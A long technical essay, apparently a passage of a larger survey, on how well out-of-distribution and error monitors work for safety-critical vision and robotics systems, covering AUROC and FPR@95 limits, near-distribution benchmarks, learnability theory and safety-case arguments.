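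Over the same change, false alarms in normal conditions fell from 4.6% of windows to 0.2%, or from about 55 an hour to two or three at 1,200 windows an hour. Stocco and Calzana report that at stricter settings, detections and false alarms both came close to zero, which made the predictor useless. These results are from 2019 and concern crash warnings, so they don't directly give the miss rate for unfamiliar images. But the trade-off between misses and false alarms applies to any score for which familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

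### AUROC and FPR@95

Researchers rarely report results at a threshold a car could use. Like most others in the field, Park and colleagues summarise their detector's performance with AUROC and FPR@95.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, a researcher lowers the threshold step by step from a very high value and plots the share of out-of-distribution images caught against the share of in-distribution images rejected. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random out-of-distribution image scores higher than a random in-distribution image. Hendrycks and Gimpel chose AUROC because it doesn't require picking a threshold.

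A safety function can't avoid choosing a threshold. AUROC gives equal weight to every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%, but a car that checks 10 images a second and is allowed one false alarm an hour can use only rates up to 1 in 36,000. Those rates contribute at most 0.00003 to the total area, so one detector could catch every unfamiliar image at those rates and another could catch none, and their AUROCs could still match to four decimal places.

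FPR@95 is the false positive rate at a particular threshold, but papers differ on which images count as positives. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues treat in-distribution images as positives, so their FPR@95 is the miss rate, the share of out-of-distribution images the detector lets through, when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Zhang and colleagues treat out-of-distribution images as positives, so their FPR@95 is the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of out-of-distribution images. Figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

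With the first definition, FPR@95 is the miss rate of a detector that raises 1,800 false alarms an hour. It doesn't reveal the miss rate at a tolerable setting, which can be far worse. For illustration, assume that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow two bell curves of equal width. The AUROC then determines how far apart the curves are, and the miss rate follows for any threshold:

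| AUROC | Miss rate at 1,800 false alarms an hour (FPR@95) | Miss rate at 360 an hour | Miss rate at 1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 43% | 70% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 50% | 96% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 17% | 77% |

Real scores don't exactly follow bell curves, and their extreme values can make a detector perform better or worse than in this example. But the detector here has an AUROC of 0.99, which would look excellent in a benchmark, and it still misses three-quarters of unfamiliar images when limited to one false alarm an hour.

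AUROC and FPR@95 are also unaffected by how common unfamiliar images are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is much more common than the other. Suppose 1 image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 75% of those and 5% of the rest. In an hour it will catch 2.7 unfamiliar images on average and raise 1,800 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 670 will be correct.

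### Alarms and misses in a video stream

The hourly figures so far count images, but a camera's images are not independent. Consecutive frames are so alike that Borg and colleagues kept all frames from one video together when they split their data into training and validation sets. If a familiar but slightly odd parked van pushes the score over the threshold in one frame, it will probably do so in the next.

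False alarms therefore tend to come in clusters. The 1,800 an hour might come as 60 bursts of 30 images, one burst a minute. A burst every minute would disturb the driver less than an alarm every two seconds, but still far too often. Clustering also makes the false alarm rate harder to measure, because an hour of video contains much less evidence than 36,000 independent images would.

The correlation is more dangerous for misses. Suppose a detector misses 25% of unfamiliar images, and an unfamiliar object stays in view for three seconds, or 30 frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the object in all 30 frames would be 0.25³⁰, less than one in a billion billion. If all the frames got the same result, it would be 25%. The true chance is somewhere in between, and the miss rate per image is not enough to calculate it.

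Engineers can combine the scores of several frames, but the benefit depends on how correlated those scores are. Stocco and Calzana average the most recent reconstruction errors so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm. This filters out brief disturbances, but not an odd-looking van that stays in view. They also count repeated alarms as one while the car is responding to the first.

SMIRK has the opposite rule. Once its autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK treats that object as an anomaly in all later frames. Borg and colleagues can do this because each of their scenarios contains only one object. The rule reduces misses, since a single high score is enough, but it increases false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 5% per image and independent frames, the chance of rejecting a familiar object at least once in 30 frames would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. In SMIRK the familiar object is a pedestrian,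 and the car would not brake. Engineers have to test a real system on whole video sequences, and count missed objects rather than missed images, to find out where it lies between these extremes.

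## Why do detectors miss inputs that resemble the training data?

Detectors most often miss near-distribution inputs, which closely resemble a model's training data but are not what it was built for. For the pedestrian detector, these include the scarecrows and shop-window dummies that SMIRK's tests left out. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks of ordinary photos, not from driving.

### Near and far images

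In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues divided unfamiliar images into near and far groups, a split that later studies still use. In the main test, a classifier learns the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k from about 1.3 million photos, and a detector then has to reject photos of anything else. The far group includes plants and close-ups of textures. The near group consists of two datasets: SSB-hard, which has 980 classes from ImageNet's larger parent collection, ImageNet-21k, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-picked photos.

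With ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the maximum softmax probability method from 2016 reached an AUROC of 0.852 on the far group and 0.760 on the near group. ASH, a 2023 method that prunes the network's features before computing a score, reached 0.957 and 0.782, a gain of about ten points on the far group and two on the near group.

Part of this gap comes from how the near and far groups were defined. Zhang and colleagues found ImageNet's classes too diverse to define "near" by meaning, so they put the datasets that detectors did badly on into the near group. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photos in 10 and 100 classes, they grouped datasets by content instead, and the gap is less regular. Images that look similar to a person may not look similar to a classifier. On CIFAR-100, the softmax score does slightly better on near images of other objects (0.803) than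 on far images such as digits and textures (0.778).

On the ImageNet split, detectors still score lower on near images than on far ones. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) ran 18 detectors on three classifiers. Without their own addition, no detector scored above 0.801 on near images, while the best scored 0.957 on far ones.

### Photos that people had mislabelled

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found harder near-distribution images inside ImageNet itself. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation photos and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each of these using a language model's description, a reverse image search, the original label and pictures of the most similar classes. A third joined when they disagreed.

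The annotators kept a photo only if they could agree on a specific name for its subject and that name was not one of the 1,000 classes. They kept 655 photos, found that another 962 showed one of the 1,000 classes, and could not decide on the other 980. One of the 655 shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, originally labeled "electric ray". More than half of the 655 show something closely related to the class on the original label, such as a different breed or a nearly identical instrument.

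Rozumnyi and colleagues then tested eight classifiers with 21 detectors each. The best combination missed 64.4% of the photos with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. They also compared benchmarks using one large classifier, EVA02-L, and the best detector for each set:

| Unfamiliar images | Number | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.998 |
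| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The likelier explanation for the last row is where the photos came from. Sampling error is too small to explain it, at less than four percentage points either way for 655 photos. NINCO's photos came from outside ImageNet, so they may also differ from ImageNet photos in style, and a detector can use that difference without recognising that the object is new. The Fi-ImageNet-1k photos went through ImageNet's own collection process, and people had already mistaken them for one of its classes.

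This makes it a deliberately severe test, so 65% does not predict the rate for odd objects on the road. But objects that even people confuse with familiar ones are a legitimate concern in a safety argument. The 655 photos also make up 1.3% of the validation set, so developers who set a threshold on held-out "familiar" images may unknowingly include such photos.

A badly built benchmark can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a near-distribution test on documents that gave an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The model had been trained on the class that the test treated as unfamiliar. When the model was retrained without that class, the AUROC rose to 0.911. An audit of 24 standard benchmark pairs found no sign that the usual pairing of separate datasets causes this error.

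### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck, and dogs have both. Training didn't reward features that would tell cats from dogs, so the dogs' features landed among those of the cats. Because the features don't contain the difference between the two animals, no distance formula can recover it.

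To measure how much is missing in larger classifiers, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information no real detector would have. It still could not fully separate the two on the harder datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, but this slightly overstates the result, since their oracle was linear and a more flexible one might have separated the images better.

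Even when the features contain the difference, a distance measure can miss it because irrelevant features also vary. Suppose an image has 500 independent features, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a familiar image from the mean is then about 500, give or take √(2 × 500) ≈ 32. An unfamiliar object that is off by 5 in a single feature adds 25 on average, which is less than that normal variation. If the detector used only ten features, including the right one, the squared distance would be about 10, give or take 4.5, and an extra 25 would be easy to detect.

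Li and colleagues found this effect in real classifiers. When they kept only the most useful feature directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and iNaturalist.

Scores from the network's outputs can also fail because they measure uncertainty about which known class to choose. A photo with several objects in it is familiar but has no single correct label. Li and colleagues found that the scores separated such photos from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Unfamiliar images can also get confident answers. The classifiers were no less confident on photos of striped textures than on familiar photos, and across 14 classifiers the output-based scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar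 images on average.

Shin and Kim describe the same failure in terms of features. An out-of-distribution image that resembles the training data activates the features typical of its predicted class much as a real member of the class would, while an image far from the training data mostly fails to activate them.

### Better models of the inputs

A generative model doesn't depend on class labels, so it might seem to avoid these problems. Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example that a better model of familiar data can be a worse detector. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data scores an input by its distance from 0. Write X for a random familiar input and X′ for an unfamiliar one. The AUROC is the probability that X′ lies further from 0:

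P(|X′| > |X|) = Φ(√2)² + (1 − Φ(√2))² ≈ 0.86

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now take an absurdly wrong model, centred far below 0. It simply ranks inputs by size, and its AUROC is

P(X′ > X) = Φ(√2) ≈ 0.92

The wrong model has the higher AUROC because its error happens to point away from the unfamiliar inputs. If those inputs lay around −2 instead, its AUROC would be 0.08. Developers can't choose a helpful error in advance without knowing where the unfamiliar inputs lie.

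The same thing happened with real features. As Li and colleagues made a model of ImageNet features less accurate, its detection steadily improved. They also found that the Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, can fail badly as a detector when its training loss is used as the score.

More elaborate scores have improved diffusion-based detectors, but not clearly beyond the plain softmax score. *DUO* (2026) uses two signals from a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from images, and reaches an average AUROC of 0.835 on near pairs of CIFAR datasets, against 0.794 for an earlier diffusion method. The plain softmax score averages 0.842 on nominally the same pairs in OpenOOD v1.5, although the set-ups may differ in detail.

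### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

Developers could show the model unfamiliar images during training. Li and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to sort images into keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. It then put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble the familiar classes more than they resemble cups.

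Training a classifier to be unsure about a broad set of outliers improved detection on most of the benchmarks tested. It did not help with handwritten digits, and it lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects under changed conditions, such as noisy images. For a car, the better detection would not justify this loss, because the car must still recognize people in the rain.

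Measuring disagreement among several trained networks, called an ensemble, doesn't solve the problem either. The networks' predictions agree more as the training data grows, and with unlimited data they would agree on everything, including objects absent from that data.

### How far newer methods close the gap

Larger networks with broader pre-training have greatly improved detection on the older benchmarks. With the best detector for each benchmark, EVA02-L reaches an AUROC of 0.967 on NINCO and 0.927 on SSB-hard, well above any result in Shin and Kim's tests of smaller classifiers. The SSB-hard figure may be inflated, though, because EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21k, the collection that supplied SSB-hard's classes, and had probably learned many of the supposedly unfamiliar classes by name.

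Size helps much less on Fi-ImageNet-1k. ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, misses 80.2% of the photos with its best detector, while DINOv3-7B, about 260 times as large, misses 64.4%. Li and colleagues likewise found that even the largest model they compared, pre-trained on internet-scale data, lost more than five points of AUROC on ImageNet-OOD because of features that did not separate the images.

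Another approach uses text-image models. CLIP, the best-known one, learned from 400 million captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar feature vectors. Developers can therefore describe the familiar classes in words and list other things an image might show. The detector rejects an image if the other things account for too much of its total similarity to the descriptions.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several such lists with SigLIP2-g, a newer model of this type. With only the 1,000 class names, it missed 71.8% of Fi-ImageNet-1k. A list drawn from a general dictionary lowered the miss rate to 68.9%, and a language model's list of 20 close relatives of every class lowered it to 51.3%. Combining the two lists gave 51.2%, the lowest of any usable combination they tested. When they supplied the correct names of the 522 objects in the test, the miss rate dropped to 6.0%.

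This model's features therefore distinguish almost all of the photos, but the detector lacks the right list. A list helps with hazards that engineers can name, such as scarecrows, dummies and statues, because they can add and test each one. A list offers much less protection against an object nobody thought of, which is what an out-of-distribution detector is usually meant to catch.

In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) choose the list by comparing candidate words with images of the familiar classes. During operation, they extend it using images that the detector has confidently rejected. On OpenOOD's near group, this raised the AUROC from 0.767, the previous best for methods without extra training, to 0.822. The FPR@95 fell only from 67.5% to 65.4%, which is still almost four times the 17.0% for far images. Extending the list during operation also means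 that the detector in use is no longer exactly the one its developers tested.

Shin and Kim's method, PLUS, adds a signal to an existing detector. They train a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few units from a dictionary of 6,144. For each class, they pick the 16 units most active in its training images. For a new image, PLUS measures how unusual the image is along the directions of the predicted class's 16 units, relative to how much that class normally varies. It then adds half of this value, suitably scaled, to the existing detector's score.

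PLUS raised near AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven classifiers. The gains were large for weak detectors, such as the energy detector on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 (0.624 to 0.733). For one of the strongest detectors, an improved Mahalanobis distance on the same network, near AUROC rose from 0.799 to 0.811, but far AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.923.

Shin and Kim build on OpenOOD's code, which treats FPR@95 as a false alarm rate. By that definition, the improved Mahalanobis distance with PLUS would have to reject 64% of familiar images to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, compared with 66% without PLUS. The lowest figure for any detector on their three main classifiers is 61%, which is too high for a car to drive.

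### The miss rate as a test result

A detector's miss rate comes from a test set, just as the pedestrian detector's error rate does. It can be written in the same form:

m = Σ Q(x) · M(x)

where the sum runs over unfamiliar inputs, Q(x) is how often each one occurs among them, and M(x) is 1 if the detector accepts it and 0 if it raises an alarm. Benchmark designers choose Q when they choose the images.

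*Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measured how much a result can depend on that choice. Some detectors fit part of their score to unfamiliar images. Researchers usually check the fit on other images from the same dataset, which catches a detector that has memorised individual images, but not one that has learned to recognise the dataset. Lee and Kang instead fitted a detector on all the unfamiliar datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

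For a linear score fitted to the features, the average AUROCs were:

| Familiar images | Usual check | Whole dataset held out | Score with no fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

On ImageNet, about three-quarters of the apparent gain from fitting disappeared. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector ended up worse than a simple score that used no unfamiliar images.

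The geometry explains why. A linear fit points from the average familiar image towards the average unfamiliar image it was given. Let Δ be the displacement from the familiar images to the test dataset, in units of normal spread, and θ the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other datasets. A detector fitted on the test dataset itself separates the two groups by ‖Δ‖. One fitted on the other datasets separates them by only ‖Δ‖ cos θ, so the loss is

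‖Δ‖ · (1 − cos θ)

If ‖Δ‖ is 3 and cos θ is 0.4, the separation falls from 3 to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and if the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.80. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the losses predicted by this formula had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

Lee and Kang also found that a fit's AUROC is inflated more when its inputs show which class each distance belongs to. They gave the fit an image's distances to all the class means, either in class order or sorted by size. In class order, the fit can learn that a particular dataset tends to lie near a particular class, and its AUROC on ImageNet was inflated by 8.3 points. Sorting the distances removes the link between each distance and its class, and the inflation fell to 3.1 points. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset, which is common practice, caused no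 inflation.

Many detectors aren't fitted on unfamiliar images, so this inflation doesn't affect them, but their scores still may not carry over to another network. In Shin and Kim's tests, ASH was the strongest method on ResNet-50, with a near-OOD AUROC of 0.782, but it scored 0.532 on ViT-B/16 and 0.465 on Swin-T, another transformer. Developers can therefore cite a detector's published score in an argument only if it was measured on the network they use. Otherwise, they have to repeat the test on theirs.

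The miss rate depends on the mix of unfamiliar inputs, even when the network, detector and threshold are fixed. The improved Mahalanobis distance on EVA02-L misses 16.9% of NINCO and 65.0% of Fi-ImageNet-1k. If one unfamiliar object in ten were as hard to detect as those in Fi-ImageNet-1k and the rest were like those in NINCO, it would miss 22% overall. If half were that hard to detect, it would miss 41%. These figures assume a detector that rejects 5% of familiar images, which is far too many for a car.

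An engineer who writes "the detector misses 17% of unfamiliar objects" in a safety case is assuming that unfamiliar objects on the road will resemble those in the benchmark, in kind and in proportion. This is a second stationarity assumption, made to support the first. It is harder to defend because developers can collect a fair sample of ordinary traffic but not of the things they failed to foresee.

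Developers can defend a narrower claim, such as a miss rate for shop-window dummies, measured after keeping all dummies out of development. SMIRK's developers followed the right procedure by Lee and Kang's standard when they kept separate shapes for each round of testing.

### What theory can guarantee

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives mathematical reasons to doubt that better engineering will produce a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input. The paper extends *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), which won an outstanding paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

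They imagine a training procedure A that receives a sample S of n familiar examples and produces a detector. The detector then faces a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Its risk R is its expected loss on that mixture, which counts both missed unfamiliar inputs and mistakes on familiar ones. Detection is "learnable" for a given set of situations if one procedure satisfies

E[R(A(S))] − inf R(h) ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

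in every situation in the set, where inf R(h) is the lowest risk that any available detector h could achieve. In other words, with enough familiar data the procedure must come close to the best possible result whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

No procedure can produce a good detector for every possible situation. Two situations that differ only in their unfamiliar inputs may provide exactly the same sample of familiar ones. The procedure then produces the same detector for both, although the best detector for one may be bad for the other. Ordinary classification differs because its training data contain examples of every class.

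Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. In that case, for detectors built on standard fully connected networks, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but the number is so large that the guarantee has no practical value.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even under a weaker definition of learnability that lets the required number of examples vary from one situation to another. The paper also identifies conditions under which detection does work, such as when every unfamiliar input is guaranteed to lie more than a known distance τ from every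 possible familiar one.

When every unfamiliar input lies more than τ from all familiar ones, one procedure effectively accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training example and rejects it otherwise. It never misses an unfamiliar input, because none lies that close to a training example. It raises many false alarms at first, but fewer as training examples fill in the familiar region. Detection is also learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the density of either group changes smoothly enough.

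By definition, near-distribution inputs have a small gap τ, and detection quickly gets harder as τ shrinks. Covering a region with balls of half the radius takes roughly 2ᵈ times as many balls in d dimensions, or about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions.

These worst-case theorems don't show that any particular detector will fail on the road. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both meaning and style, which fits the good results on far benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties that the worst case lacks. Anyone who relies on such a property in a safety argument has to state it and give evidence for it.

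The evidence also has to concern the representation that the detector uses. Cats and dogs differ visibly in photos, so there may well be a gap between them in the pixels. But the detector measured distances in the features of the classifier for airplanes, cats and trucks, where there was almost no gap between cats and dogs.

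## Is an unfamiliar input the same as an unsafe one?

Suppose the pedestrian detector had a flawless novelty alarm that caught even the unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training data. The alarm would still flag some images that the detector reads correctly and miss some familiar images that it misreads.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | A woman crosses at noon and the network reports her. No alarm. | A man in dark clothes crosses at night, as in many training images, and the network overlooks him. No alarm. |
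| Unfamiliar image | Someone crosses in carnival costume and the network reports a person. Alarm. | The person in costume carries a mattress and the network reports a clear road. Alarm. |

The out-of-distribution alarm does not help the man in dark clothes. When the network recognises the person in costume, the alarm interrupts a car that would have responded correctly.

Errors on familiar images can outnumber errors on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a network processes 10,000 images and gets the only unfamiliar one wrong. If its error rate on familiar images is 3%, it also gets about 300 of those wrong. A detector that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones would then catch only one of about 301 errors.

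### Out-of-model-scope detection

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's real job is to reject wrong predictions, and that novelty is only a stand-in for error. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the correct answer for x. A perfect out-of-model-scope monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects every other. Its boundary depends on the network, so retraining the network moves it.

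They also consider this boundary better defined than the boundary of the training distribution. They brightened photos in steps, and at one step a classifier's accuracy had dropped by about 13%, but it still got over 80% of the photos right. People can disagree about whether those photos are out of distribution, but it's usually clear whether each prediction is correct.

They paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number photos of SVHN) with nine unfamiliar ones. Of the nine, three contained new classes, three contained familiar photos that they had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to make a network fail. Testing two networks on each pair gave 54 scenarios.

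They first used the known labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector, and counted how many of the network's errors it caught. With new classes, the median share caught was below 93%, although the network is by definition wrong on every image from a new class. The detector did worse on altered photos and attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

Even 93% is flattering, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. If they make up a share q of all images and the network misreads all of them, along with a share e of the familiar ones, a perfect novelty detector catches

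q / (q + (1 − q) · e)

of the errors. With q = 50% and e = 7.5%, that is 93%. With the pedestrian detector's q = 0.01% and e = 3%, it is 0.3%.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, scoring each separately on detecting unfamiliar images and on detecting errors. Four used the softmax or energy score, with or without a step called ReAct that clips extreme feature values. The fifth used the Mahalanobis distance. The sixth, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any input whose features fall outside them.

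The two criteria ranked the monitors differently. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out in the same way at catching unfamiliar images. ReAct's benefit also showed most clearly when errors were the target. A developer who picks a monitor from a novelty benchmark may therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. (Apart from Outside-the-Box, which needs no threshold, the monitors used the threshold that gave the best balance of misses and false alarms, a luxury that nobody has in advance.)

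The error criterion also points to an easy improvement, which is to fit Outside-the-Box without the training photos that the classifier misreads. These photos tend to be outliers that stretch the boxes. One of the classifiers misread 127 of its 50,000 training photos. Leaving out misread photos raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in wrongly rejected predictions.

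Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, keep both criteria and give each a separate score and threshold. The system accepts a prediction only if the image looks familiar enough and the network's confidence is high enough. They trained one CIFAR-100 classifier normally and another with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training photos into each other. The CutMix network was better at flagging handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but worse at assigning low confidence to its mistakes. The normally trained network did better when both tasks were scored together. Adding a novelty score helped with images very unlike the training data but made little difference with similar ones.

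Detecting errors directly is a clearer goal than detecting novelty, but it isn't easier. For a yes-or-no question like the pedestrian detector's, a perfect error monitor would give the car a perfect pedestrian detector, because the car could reverse every answer the monitor rejected.

### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario, Guérin and colleagues used both criteria in their runway study. They classify a monitor as OOD if it uses only the input, and as out-of-model-scope (OMS) if it uses the network's features or outputs. By this rule, monitors based on softmax, energy, Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour scores are all OMS monitors, although the scores' inventors presented them as novelty detectors.

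The network had to draw a box around the runway in each of 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. It erred on 20.2% of the images by a strict standard. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude lay within a normal landing approach. The OOD monitor measured brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are), and rejected images with extreme values. The OMS monitor drew boxes around the network's outputs for correct detections, much like Outside-the-Box.

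In this table, the rejections are shares of all images, and the last column follows from them:

| Monitor | Wrong predictions rejected | Right predictions rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected so many good predictions that the error rate on the accepted images barely fell. The overall error rate was 20.2%. The OOD monitor rejected 19.1% of the images, and the errors it caught made up 4.1% of all images. If it had picked images at random, that share would have been 0.191 × 20.2% = 3.9%, so its alarms gave almost no information about errors. The monitor was deliberately simple, and a more sophisticated one might do better.

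The gains from the three monitors nearly add up, but this is weak evidence for Dario and colleagues' conclusion that the monitors complement each other. Three monitors rejecting images at random, at the same individual rates, would together have caught about 8.6%, not far below the actual 9.7%.

Corrupting the images changed the results. In the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of images. The OOD monitor rejected nearly all of those, but it also rejected 94% of the images that the network got right. With the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, while the OMS monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. An OMS monitor uses the network's own signals, so it can fail along with the network. A moderate frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the error rate to 38.6%, and the two monitors together caught less than a third of those errors.

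They conclude that the monitors reject too many good predictions for use in safety-critical systems.

The term "out-of-model-scope" has since acquired another meaning. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, use it for images in which a network fails to find the features it relies on. They broke the internal features of a runway network into 512 recurring components, such as runway edges and threshold markings. A simple classifier using about 34 of these components could tell images with a runway from crops that left out all four of its corners, with an AUROC of 0.96. The classifier can show whether a runway is present, but not whether the network locates the corners accurately, and an error in their location is what would mislead the aircraft.

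### Harmless and harmful novelty for a robot arm

An image classifier is right or wrong at once, but a robot's mistakes may take time to do damage. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated robot arm trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to pick up a box and move it to a target. It succeeded in 99 of 100 runs. They then changed the task in five ways, ran each version 100 times without retraining the arm, and counted a run as critical if the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 cm onto the table.

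They compared three detectors. The first measured the distance from the current state to the most similar state seen in training. The second predicted several steps ahead and measured the error. The third, PEDM, predicted the next state using a learned model of how the arm and box move, and raised an alarm when the actual state differed too much from the prediction. All three averaged an AUROC of about 0.9 for telling changed runs from unchanged ones.

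For a safety function, the alarm also has to come early enough. For each critical run, Haider and colleagues worked backwards to find the last moment at which freezing the arm would have prevented the drop. An alarm before that moment counted as a success, and an alarm in a run without a drop counted as false. The thresholds accepted 99% of familiar time steps. These are the results for PEDM, the best of the three on average:

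| Change | Critical runs | AUROC for the change | Drops caught in time | Alarms in runs without a drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

Averaged over the five changes, the detectors caught 52% to 65% of drops in time and raised an alarm in 81% to 85% of runs without a drop. If a detector raises an alarm about a large box that the arm never drops, the alarm counts as a success when the detector is scored on detecting unfamiliar inputs, but as a false alarm when it is scored on predicting drops.

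The fallback of freezing the arm explains much of the moving-box result, which looks like the worst failure. The percentages appear to count all 68 drops, but freezing could have prevented only 27 of them. With the heavy box, freezing could have prevented all 30 drops, and PEDM raised the alarm late or not at all for 17. The moving box is a good example of why *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) argues for judging how competently the whole robot copes with unfamiliar conditions.

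Requiring a second sign of trouble can reduce false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to robots that learn from human demonstrations and can generate several possible plans for the same situation. Its method, FIPER, raises an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the generated plans are also scattered. It allows for plans that fall into a few clear groups, since passing an obstacle on the left or on the right may be equally sensible. In five simulated and real environments, FIPER predicted failures more accurately and earlier than existing methods.

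Because FIPER requires both signs, it can't raise more false alarms than either sign would alone. It also raises no alarm when a failure occurs in a familiar situation, however scattered the plans are.

### What the safety case covers

Defenders of novelty detection can accept all these results because they don't claim that unfamiliar inputs are always misread. Hodge and colleagues stress that safety claims are conditional on the declared operational design domain. The claim no longer applies outside that domain, even if the output happens to be right. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) similarly holds that a network's output can no longer be considered reliable outside its domain, and suggests switching to a redundant channel or an emergency mode.

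Kläs and colleagues assume on statistical grounds that the component fails on every input outside the domain, because there are infinitely many such inputs and no way to test a representative sample of them. The component may answer some of them correctly, but an engineer could not count on that.

This reply is sound for a car that has left its declared domain, but less convincing for an unfamiliar input within that domain. The person in carnival costume is crossing an ordinary city street in daylight, so the claimed average error rate already covers that image. The alarm indicates that the developers have little evidence about images of this kind, but it doesn't void the claim.

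Kläs and colleagues also treat the two kinds of monitor differently when calculating failure rates. Developers can measure an error monitor on a representative test set. If it flags 85 of 200 failures, they can claim with 99.99% confidence that it catches at least about 30% of failures. In the stop-sign example, this raises the maximum failure rate allowed for the sign detector itself from 0.15% to 0.21%. Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to justify a catch rate for an advanced novelty detector, because nobody has a representative set of inputs from outside the domain. They recommend using one as a last line of defence but leaving it out of the calculation. The calculation can include a simple check, such as using GPS to detect that a car approved for Germany has crossed the border.

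But the 30% comes from test data, so it holds in operation only if operating conditions resemble the test conditions. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (2023) proposes linking novelty and error by showing that the network's error rate stays below a limit across all inputs that the detector accepts. This proposal has the same limitation, because that error rate is also an average over the validation conditions.

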